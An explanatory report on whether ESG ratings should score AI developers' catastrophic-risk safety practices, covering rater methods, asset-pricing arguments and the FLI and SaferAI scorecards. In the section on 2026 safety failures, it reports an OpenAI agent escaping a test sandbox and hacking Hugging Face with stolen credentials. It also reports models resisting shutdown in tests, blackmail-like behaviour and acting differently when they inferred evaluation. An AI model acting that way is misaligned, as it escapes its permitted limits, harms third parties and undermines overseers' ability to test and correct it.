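# Should ESG Ratings Cover AI Companies' Catastrophic-Risk Safety Practices?

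## What ESG ratings say about AI developers now

An ESG rating is a score of a company's environmental, social and governance risks or impacts, which a rating firm sells or publishes for investors. The environmental part covers issues such as emissions and water use, the social part covers the treatment of workers and customers, and the governance part covers who controls the company and who can hold them to account. Two of the best-known raters are MSCI, which also runs stock market indexes, and Sustainalytics, which is part of the investment research firm Morningstar and covered more than 16,000 companies in 2024. Banks, fund managers and insurers use the scores to choose investments and manage risk. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), a law on ESG raters, some raters charge the investors who use the scores and others charge the companies they rate.

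Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are mostly new to ESG ratings. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have been rated for years as large technology companies. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public only in June 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. Their arrival raises the question of whether ESG ratings should cover catastrophic risk, which is the risk that misuse of AI, or AI acting against its developers' intentions, causes harm on the scale of mass death or humanity losing control of AI. *Anthropic’s S-1* (Hawthorne, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own prospectus warns of risks to humanity.

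Catastrophic-risk safety practices are the steps a developer takes to prevent catastrophic harm. They include testing models for dangerous capabilities, publishing a safety framework (a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them), letting outsiders review the work, and giving someone the power to halt a release.

ESG ratings are easy to confuse with credit ratings, which are opinions on whether a borrower will repay its debts. MSCI gave SpaceX the lowest possible ESG rating on 11 June 2026, and by 19 June all three major credit agencies had rated it investment grade, according to Euronews' *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (2026). The two ratings are compatible because a founder's nearly unchecked control may worry minority shareholders a good deal but bondholders very little, as long as the company pays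 its interest.

Safety scorecards, such as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, compare AI developers on their safety practices alone. They are usually free and are meant for the public as much as for investors. ESG raters cover every industry, and an AI developer's safety practices are at most one of dozens of items they assess.

### Risk to the company, or risk from it

Raters include issues they consider material. An issue is financially material if it could change a company's value enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Double materiality also covers the company's effects on society and the environment. If a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack, a rater applying financial materiality would count the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that the developer would face, while a rater applying double materiality would also count the harm to the victims.

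Both big raters use the financial test. MSCI describes its ratings as a measure of a company's resilience to financially relevant sustainability risks, not of whether the company benefits society, according to Eco-Business' *SpaceX’s rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores*. Sustainalytics measures how far ESG issues put a company's enterprise value (the worth of the whole business, including debt) at risk.

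### How Sustainalytics builds a score

*ESG Risk Ratings* (2025), Sustainalytics' guide for the companies it rates, explains that analysts sort companies into 138 peer groups and decide each year which ESG issues are material for each group. An issue is material if it would probably have a significant effect on the enterprise value of a typical company in the group, and if a reasonable investor would want to know about it.

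The analysts then estimate exposure, which is how much of each risk a company faces. They multiply the peer group's exposure by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 is the group average.

Sustainalytics next sets the manageable share, the part of the risk that a company's management could remove if it did everything right. The share ranges from 30% to 100% and is the same for every company in a peer group. Sustainalytics gives five reasons why management may be unable to remove some of the risk: the nature of the product, the limits of technology, human error, outside actors and the complexity of systems.

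The management score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the manageable risk that the company has in fact dealt with. For large companies the analysts build it from 70 to 90 indicators of policies, programmes to carry them out, performance figures and involvement in controversies. What remains is the unmanaged risk:

unmanaged risk = exposure × (1 − manageable share × management score ÷ 100)

A hypothetical company has 12 points of exposure to an issue, a manageable share of 60% and a management score of 50. Management could remove 7.2 points and has removed half of them, leaving 8.4 points of unmanaged risk. Perfect management would still leave 4.8. Analysts add up the unmanaged risk from all the issues, along with a baseline for corporate governance and what Sustainalytics calls systemic issues. A total under 10 points is rated Negligible, 10 to 20 Low, 20 to 30 Medium, 30 to 40 High,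 and 40 or more Severe.

All five reasons for unmanageable risk seem to fit a frontier AI model rather well, which argues for a low manageable share. But a low share narrows the gap between developers' scores. With an exposure of 12 and a share of 30%, a developer with perfect practices scores 8.4 and one that does nothing scores 12. With a share of 100%, they would score 0 and 12. So a rater who took the danger seriously, and judged it mostly beyond anyone's control, would give careful and reckless developers similar scores.

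A developer's rating also depends on its peer group. If frontier developers are grouped with ordinary software companies, analysts can set a developer's exposure to any issue at no more than twice the group's average, which would be low for catastrophic risk because the typical company in the group can't cause a catastrophe. An issue that analysts left off the group's list can still enter a single company's rating as what Sustainalytics calls idiosyncratic risk, but only after an event in the two most severe of its five controversy grades. That rule is reasonable for chemical spills, but it acts too late for a risk whose first serious instance could be a catastrophe.

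### Anthropic's High rating

Sustainalytics gave Anthropic a High ESG Risk Rating (30 to 39.99 points) shortly before its listing. In an article for Morningstar, Lupu (2026) attributes the rating mainly to product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics.

Lupu thinks business ethics may prove the most important of these in the long term, because of worries about conflicts of interest that have little to do with dangerous models. Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its investors and business partners. Anthropic has committed $819 billion to computing capacity, and Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of that involves suppliers with their own AI ambitions, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

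Catastrophic risk falls mainly under product governance, which is roughly how a company answers for what its products do. Lupu puts harmful outputs, misuse and the consequences of more autonomous systems under this heading, so it would presumably cover both a chatbot's bad advice and its help with a biological weapon. Lupu lists as strengths Anthropic's safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy), the Safety and Risk Committee on its board, and its certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The existence of these three things doesn't establish whether the company's tests would catch a dangerous model, or whether the committee could stop its release. Lupu similarly says of governance in general that investors need evidence that controls work, as well as statements of intent.

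Lupu finds Anthropic's disclosure meaningful on safety, privacy and cybersecurity. The gaps are in how the company manages conflicts of interest, intellectual property and legal compliance, and in its lack of a full ESG report. Johnson (2026) reported the label in the ESG trade press the day before the listing, in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*. It would be a mistake to read "high risk" there as a judgement on Anthropic's safeguards against catastrophe.

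A separate Sustainalytics report on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026), gets closer to the subject. It compares the two companies on six dimensions: political and societal stewardship, integrity, risk and safety, accountability, transparency, and environmental stewardship. It draws on two events of 2026. A US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model worldwide within days of launch, and OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack looks like a small case of the loss of control over AI that some people worry about. But Sustainalytics examines both events for financial reasons, to learn what the swing in Anthropic's valuation reveals about the risk of government intervention and which signals would let an investor spot trouble before it affects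 revenue or margins.

Catastrophic risk gets even less attention when the AI developer is part of a larger technology company. *The ESG Risks Clouding the Magnificent Seven's AI Boom* (Richter, 2026) sets out Sustainalytics' view of seven large companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. One of the most significant risks it describes is failure to meet climate targets, as data centres push up emissions. It also raises concerns about water scarcity, privacy, cybersecurity, labour and business ethics. Weapons misuse and loss of control are not among the headline risks, although Google's models compete directly with Anthropic's and any catastrophic risk they pose should therefore be comparable.

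### An assessment of effects on society

Researchers at Oxford looked at Anthropic from the other side of double materiality. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (March 2026) introduced "Silicon Boundaries", a framework the group developed with Theia Finance Labs. Each boundary is a threshold beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, including shared reality, political stability, mental health, financial stability and the environment. Another category covers safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence.

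Ben Caldecott and Jakob Thomä applied the framework to Anthropic just before its listing. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) reports that the company's business directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. Its record may ease the pressure on 4 of these, may add pressure on 8, and is mixed on the other 8.

Several of the points in Anthropic's favour are catastrophic-risk safety practices or closely related to them. The company has safeguards that should block a narrow class of help with biological and chemical weapons. It refuses to let customers use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and it publishes incident accounts and risk reports. Two of its outside evaluators, METR and SecureBio, may publish their findings without its approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. This arrangement is more informative than a certificate because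 it concerns what outsiders can do when their findings are unwelcome. Caldecott's points against the company are the hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments that it now has an incentive to fill, a pace of new models that rules and institutions may not match, the displacement of workers, and financing ties that could spread losses through the financial system.

Investors could not use the assessment's tally of "4, 8 and 8" to rank Anthropic against OpenAI. The assessment gives the likely direction of each effect but not its size, and the tally weights every boundary equally, so one on AI agents acting beyond oversight counts as much as one on energy use.

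### MSCI and SpaceX

MSCI gave SpaceX a CCC, the lowest grade on a scale that starts at AAA, the day before the company's $75 billion share offering. SpaceX scored 3.2 out of 10 for governance and 1 out of 10 for controversies, according to Tolomia (2026), *SpaceX stock sinks after receiving the lowest possible ESG rating*. MSCI cited high exposure to ESG risks and weak management of them. Eco-Business reported that the main governance concerns were a share structure that gives Elon Musk, the chief executive, outsized voting power, and provisions that make it harder for shareholders to challenge management. Neither report mentions how xAI tests its models. MSCI also grades companies relative to their industry peers, and SpaceX's peers are probably not AI developers, so its CCC can't be used to compare xAI's safety practices with Anthropic's.

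Musk joked in response that "unfortunately, electric rockets are impossible." It is harder to tell how investors reacted. SpaceX shares fell almost 6% in premarket trading one Monday in June, and Tolomia connected the fall with the rating. But the shares had started falling the week before, and at the previous Thursday's close they were still about 37% above their offer price.

Another rater might well have graded SpaceX differently. Eco-Business cites a 2022 study in the *Review of Finance* that compared six major ESG raters and found that they disagreed widely, mostly because they differed in what they included and how they measured it, and less because they weighted items differently. Raters would also have to decide whether to include catastrophic risk, which is hard to measure.

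### What raters in Europe must now disclose

Since 2 July 2026, EU law has required ESG raters that operate in the Union to state publicly whether a rating measures risks to the company, the company's impacts, or both, and in what proportion. They must also disclose the topics the rating covers, the weights of its environmental, social and governance parts, its time horizon, the limits of their data and methods, their main conflicts of interest and how they earn their money. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026) further requires raters to describe the specific risks or impacts and the issues that each rating product covers.

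The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises ESG raters directly, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Most raters already in business had to notify ESMA by 2 August and apply for authorisation or recognition within four months of 2 July. ESMA says they may keep operating until it decides on their applications.

The law does not regulate rating methods. It encourages raters to address both sides of double materiality but does not require them to consider catastrophic risk. In practice, investors can now read the list of issues behind a rating and see whether catastrophic risk is among them. The law exempts ratings that nonprofits give away for non-commercial purposes, which would include a free safety scorecard, but it would apply to a nonprofit that began charging investors for access.

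A rater could therefore add catastrophic risk to its method without a change in EU law, provided it disclosed the addition. It would first have to decide whether the risk belongs there, because the ratings most investors see measure danger to a company's value, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If it does belong, the remaining questions are whether anyone can score a developer's safety practices well enough to tell real precautions from good paperwork, and whether the score would change what investors or developers do.

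## Deciding whether catastrophic risk belongs in a rating

Raters usually include an issue because it has already led to fines, lawsuits or lost sales at other companies. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so catastrophic risk has no such record. Investors disagree about whether raters should include it anyway.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics' first objection concerns the probability of a catastrophe. Hawthorne, who analysed Anthropic's prospectus for Morningstar, calls the doomsday scenarios purely hypothetical and contrasts them with commercial risks, such as failed training runs, that are "real, material, and worth considering". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. But we have no past frequency to check this estimate against, and nobody could prove a rater wrong for using 0.01% instead, so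 a score that depended on such a number would mostly reflect the rater's opinion.

Even a rater who knew the odds would have trouble with the worst outcome, because no portfolio pays after human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond prices, state this formally. The price of an asset today is

V = E[M × Y]

where Y is what the asset will pay, M is the value investors now place on an extra unit of consumption in each possible future, and E is the average over those futures, weighted by their probability. After extinction M is zero, because nobody is left to spend the money. If we divide the price of one asset by the price of another that pays on the same date, the probability of extinction cancels out.

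Suppose two developers' shares would be worth $100 and $50 if humanity were certain to survive, and investors then come to believe that extinction has a 10% chance. The prices fall to $90 and $45, and the first share is still worth twice the second. So an investor who swaps shares in a reckless developer for shares in a careful one earns nothing from being right about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi needed this result to interpret bond prices and did not apply it to ESG. Critics of ESG don't seem to have used it to argue against covering catastrophic AI risk in ratings either, although it may be their best argument.

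The cancellation is not always exact. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a model in which AI shares pay best in the futures where AI is most powerful, and extinction is also most likely in those futures. Extinction risk then makes AI shares somewhat cheaper relative to other shares. This discount doesn't help a rater much, since it would apply about equally to careful and reckless developers.

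Disasters that people survive raise a similar difficulty, because a company's own practices determine only part of its exposure. If one developer's model caused mass deaths, governments might well restrict the whole industry, and the shares of that developer's most careful competitor would fall too.

Caution can also cost a company money. Hawthorne points out that Anthropic risked losing revenue and ceding ground to competitors when it held back its Claude Mythos model over security concerns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. When boards of large technology companies oppose shareholder proposals on AI, they tend to argue, more mildly, that their existing oversight is enough and that more disclosure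 could help competitors.

The last objection is that ESG funds should not use other people's savings to pursue policy aims. Republican politicians in the United States have pressed this objection hard, mostly about climate, but have not made a distinct argument about catastrophic AI risk. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that funds focused on ESG or environmental themes attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025.

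The objection readily applies to AI too. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) lists fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree, such as whether to slow progress at the frontier. Some investors mainly fear catastrophe, while others mainly fear moving too slowly or letting a rival power take the lead. A rater who gave a developer credit for delaying a release would be taking a side. Hawthorne also mentions the suspicion that frontier developers spread fear to win regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to meet, and a rating that rewarded expensive safety programmes might give them the same advantage.

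### What safety failures cost in 2026

One reply is that smaller failures, and governments' fear of large ones, already cost developers money, so the risk matters to investors even before a catastrophe. The events of 2026 partly support this.

The US government issued its order against Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's launch, over a disputed jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards), according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate. According to the company's prospectus, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the Commerce Department had restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic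 warned that something similar could happen again. How much revenue it lost is not known.

So fear of what a model might do can take a developer's best product off the market almost overnight. The case is much weaker evidence that good safety practices protect a company, because the developer that suffered is known for caution. In another dispute, Anthropic's own restrictions put its revenue at risk. In February, after a quarrel over the limits Anthropic places on military use, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the prospectus, these events may cause "material revenue losses".

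OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face is a clearer failure of safety practice. The agent escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hawthorne puts the clean-up cost at an estimated $7 million and notes that it could have been far higher if Hugging Face had gone to court. For a company worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May, that is less than a thousandth of 1% of its value.

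The legal consequences could be larger. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the company misled the public and that its development of advanced models without necessary safeguards is a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the risky ones, though the amount is unknown. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bonta called the hack one of "80 known incidents", so the state evidently doesn't regard it as an isolated accident. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

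OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, the hack gives investors better evidence about the industry than about OpenAI, and a rating that compares developers would miss most of the risk.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs, but neither company has paid a penalty yet.

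Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. Lawyers write the risk sections of a prospectus to protect the company, and they list nearly everything that could go wrong because the warnings might help in a later lawsuit.

The prospectus is more useful where it describes things that have already happened. Anthropic reports that its models have tried to resist shutdown in tests, have shown "behavior resembling blackmail", and have behaved differently when they inferred that they were being evaluated. Investors have particular reason to care about the last of these, because it makes the company's other safety tests less reliable.

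The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both closed higher on the day of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026). This is weak evidence of how investors judged the warnings, because the filing also contained a lot of news about Anthropic's growth. Lim suggests that investors may demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term as they reassess misuse and regulation.

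### Investors who own a bit of everything

A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, with holdings so diversified that when one company harms the economy, the others lose value. Such an investor should care about damage an AI developer does to other companies, even if the developer never pays for it. Advocates of responsible investment have mostly made this argument about climate change.

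In a hypothetical AI example with invented numbers, a safety measure costs a developer 1% of its value and lowers the chance of a catastrophic event by 0.1 percentage points. The event would wipe out the developer and 60% of the value of every other holding in an investor's portfolio.

In a hypothetical case, a safety measure costs an AI developer 1% of its value and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would wipe out the developer and 60% of the value of an investor's other holdings. For a pension fund with 5% of its portfolio in the developer, the measure costs 0.05% of the portfolio. The catastrophe would destroy 62% of the portfolio (the 5% in the developer plus 60% of the other 95%), so cutting the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.062%, slightly more than the measure costs. An investor who holds only the developer pays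 the full 1% and gains 0.1%, so the measure is a bad deal for that investor.

| Investor | Cost | Gain if the chance falls by 0.1 points | Gain if it falls by 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of portfolio in the developer | 0.05% | 0.062% | 0.031% |
| Everything in the developer | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

If the measure cuts the probability by only half as much, the fund loses as well. The fund breaks even at a cut of about 0.08 percentage points, and nobody can estimate a safety measure's effect on the chance of catastrophe anywhere near that precisely. So the universal-owner argument gives a diversified investor a reason to care about catastrophic risk, but it can't show that a particular precaution is worth its cost.

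The size of the holding also affects how much a measure must reduce the risk. Caldecott notes that seven companies tied to AI, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index of shares in developed countries. If a similar measure cost all seven 1% of their value, an index investor would lose 0.2% of the portfolio. The event would now destroy 68% of the portfolio, so the measures would together have to cut its probability by nearly 0.3 percentage points to justify that loss. That might be easier if every developer took part, because a precaution that one company takes alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. A universal owner probably owns the rival as well and would recover some of the lost profit, but the danger would remain.

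This reasoning also limits the argument that no portfolio pays after extinction. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of extinction lowered both share prices by a tenth and left their ratio unchanged, so an investor couldn't avoid the loss by choosing the safer company. But if the investor could persuade developers to reduce that chance, everything in the portfolio would be worth more. The sceptics' argument therefore counts against using a safety score to pick shares for protection against extinction, but not against using one to decide which companies to press.

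### Evidence from share prices

If investors already price AI risks, raters have a better case for including them. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked for evidence of this in how share prices reacted to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used pre-release MSCI scores for about 1,830 listed US companies and measured how far each company's shares moved beyond what overall market movements would predict, from one trading day before the release to ten days after it.

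Companies in the bottom fifth for ESG lost 2.9 percentage points on this measure, and those in the top fifth gained about 1 point. The penalty for a very low score was 4.8 points larger among companies heavily exposed to AI. The social part of the ratings accounted for most of the pattern, and data privacy and security was the single issue most strongly linked to it. Options that insure against a crash became relatively more expensive for low-scoring companies, but analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for them. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a higher return for bearing the risk of a rare, sudden loss.

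They then followed the shares of companies with high AI exposure through 2023 and 2024. A portfolio that bought the low scorers and bet against the high scorers returned about 55%. This fits the idea that investors are compensated for taking on risk, but it also means an investor who avoided the low scorers would have done worse over those two years. The sample is small, at 211 companies, and Ceccarelli and Wang do not claim to have found a new risk factor.

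A second test used Sam Altman's sudden removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, which drew attention to AI safety without any news about what AI could do. Companies with higher scores again did better, by about half a percentage point for a typical difference in score. They also had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024, so the ratings contained some information about how well companies avoid incidents.

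The "tail risks" in the study are rare losses from data breaches, discrimination claims and product liability suits, so it provides limited evidence about catastrophic risk. It also deliberately excludes technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than those that build it. The main result depends somewhat on the rater and the time window. Sustainalytics' scores showed no significant link until the researchers corrected for noise in the ratings, and the link with MSCI's scores was not significant in the first few days. The study does support the narrower claim that an ordinary ESG rating can pick up AI-related risks that investors care about.

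### Evidence from interest rates

Long-term interest rates might reveal whether investors expect AI to have drastic effects soon. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. In both cases, lenders would demand higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). Long-term real rates were low when the paper was written, so either investors thought transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. Because both expectations would raise rates, a rise would not show that investors feared catastrophe.

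Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected general AI sooner. The results are statistically significant over the 15 trading days either side of a release. Over 30 days, the pooled result is no longer significant once the researchers correct for testing many bonds.

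A fall is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. To explain a fall in Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. It would be odd if each impressive new AI model made investors less worried about extinction.

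Other explanations don't require that. In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, risk-free rates fall to near zero even as AI raises growth from 2% to 11%. Good news about AI might also shift wealth towards people who save more, or make government debt safer.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. With so few releases and so many possible explanations, a rater can't infer from bond yields how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Yields also wouldn't help a rater compare developers, because government bond yields are the same for every company.

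### Which arguments hold for which kind of rating

Only the argument from smaller failures works for raters that measure financial risk to the company, such as MSCI and Sustainalytics. Hacks, lawsuits and government orders can change what a developer is worth, and some of the precautions that prevent them also help prevent catastrophe. A rater could therefore assess how well a developer tests and contains its models without taking a view on extinction. The sceptics are right that extinction itself adds almost nothing to such a rating. They can also fairly ask for evidence that better practices reduce a developer's losses, and there is little so far.

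The universal-owner argument is also financial, but it doesn't fit these ratings because they measure the value of one company, not a portfolio. In the example above, a rater who looked only at the developer would count a cost of 1% and a benefit of 0.1%, and so would have reason to mark the company down for a precaution that leaves its diversified shareholders better off. To avoid this, the rater would have to estimate the damage the developer could do to everyone else, which is most of what double materiality requires.

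Under double materiality the case for inclusion is strong, because deaths count even if the victims were not shareholders. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. These estimates are for a whole society's spending and don't establish what any one company should do, but they make it hard to argue that the issue is too small for a rating of companies' effects on the world.

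The objection about policy aims still applies to this kind of rating, but it is weaker if the rater states plainly that the score measures harm to society and lets investors decide whether they want such a score. The unknown odds of a catastrophe are a harder problem, because the rater would still have to judge whether a developer's precautions make one less likely.

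## How to score a developer's safety practices

Two nonprofits already judge AI developers' precautions, and an ESG rater could borrow from either. For the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on a wide range of safety practices. SaferAI, a French research group, scores only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain SaferAI's method and rate twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They revised the study in March 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings again that July.

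### Indicators and evidence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sorts 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including pre-release tests by outsiders. Safety frameworks covers companies' published safety policies, and existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, and information sharing covers what it discloses and how it lobbies. Current harms includes privacy, watermarks, military use and scores on public safety benchmarks.

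SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. To score well on one criterion, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept from each danger, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. Every company scored below 25% on setting such limits.

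Some critics would choose different indicators. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current chatbots do. An ESG rater can keep its catastrophic-risk score narrow without settling this dispute, because its rating already covers privacy and product safety under other headings.

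The two groups also use different evidence. FLI collected public material up to 3 June 2026, including test reports, research papers and news stories, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. The survey covers information companies seldom publish, such as whether their outside testers have financial ties to them.

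SaferAI reads only the frameworks. In 2024 it also considered research papers and test reports, but some companies publish far more than others, and a paper may describe something the company did only once. The narrower method makes the comparison fairer but ignores most of the evidence about what companies actually do.

### From evidence to grades

Each FLI reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator matters. A reviewer can therefore treat one terrible failure as decisive, which a fixed formula might not allow. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, so an investor can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that one gave an A and another an F.

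SaferAI's researchers score every criterion from 0% to 100% and combine the scores using fixed weights. A company that says it "will" pause development scores higher than one that says it "may consider" pausing. Two other researchers check the scores for consistency. The researchers must still judge whether a company has addressed a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), but SaferAI publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

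No company does well under either method. FLI gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In SaferAI's March version, Anthropic led with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach only 51%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because the industries they borrowed it from had decades to develop their practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) drew a harsher conclusion from an earlier round of the ratings, and named Anthropic as a company that promotes its safety and still falls short.

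### How much the weights matter

FLI's overall grade covers much more than catastrophic risk. An ESG rater could get a narrower score by averaging only the grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. On FLI's scale, an A is worth 4.0, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. xAI received a D-, a D and an F in these three domains, so its average is (0.7 + 1.0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.57.

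| Company | FLI overall | FLI, three domains only | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.10 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.97 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.77 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.23 | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.23 | not rated |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.57 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | not rated |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | not rated |

xAI rises from seventh place to fifth. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were ahead of it mainly because they got a C- for current harms, where xAI got an F. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind halves, from 0.65 to 0.33. The three-domain figures are a little rough because letters hide decimals: the average of all six of Anthropic's letters is 2.55, while FLI's published score is 2.66.

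SaferAI's ranking is just as sensitive. Its four dimensions count equally, and Anthropic does best on governance, with 49% to OpenAI's 35%. An ESG rater that already scores governance separately might leave out this dimension to avoid counting governance twice. OpenAI would then lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and Google DeepMind would tie with Meta. Leaving it out would be hard to defend, though, because giving someone the power to halt a release is a precaution against catastrophe.

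### Do the scorecards agree?

FLI and SaferAI rank the five companies they both cover in nearly the same order. They differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separates by one percentage point. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework contains more detailed threat scenarios and firmer plans for monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's is more loosely worded.

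ESG raters agree with one another far less than the two safety scorecards do, judging by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's 2022 study in the *Review of Finance*. But the scorecard comparison covers only five companies, and the two groups did not work independently. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so its own reviewers did only the grading. Safety scorecards and ordinary ESG ratings also cover different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic comes first in FLI's index, while Sustainalytics rates its ESG risk High.

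Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Zach Stein-Perlman created it to evaluate what developers do to avert catastrophe, which is close to what an ESG rater would need to measure. But he last updated it in September 2025, and FLI, which uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, now adds newer work itself. A rating firm would be unwise to depend on the scorecard, because its data comes from one person who could stop collecting it.

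The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes in companies' safety policies instead of grading the policies. It was still active in November 2026, when its founder, Tyler Johnston, signed a public statement about Anthropic using his title of executive director of the group.

### Silence, promises and withheld evidence

Both methods depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. FLI acknowledges that it struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, for example, because they rarely reveal it. A careful developer that published nothing would probably get a bad grade.

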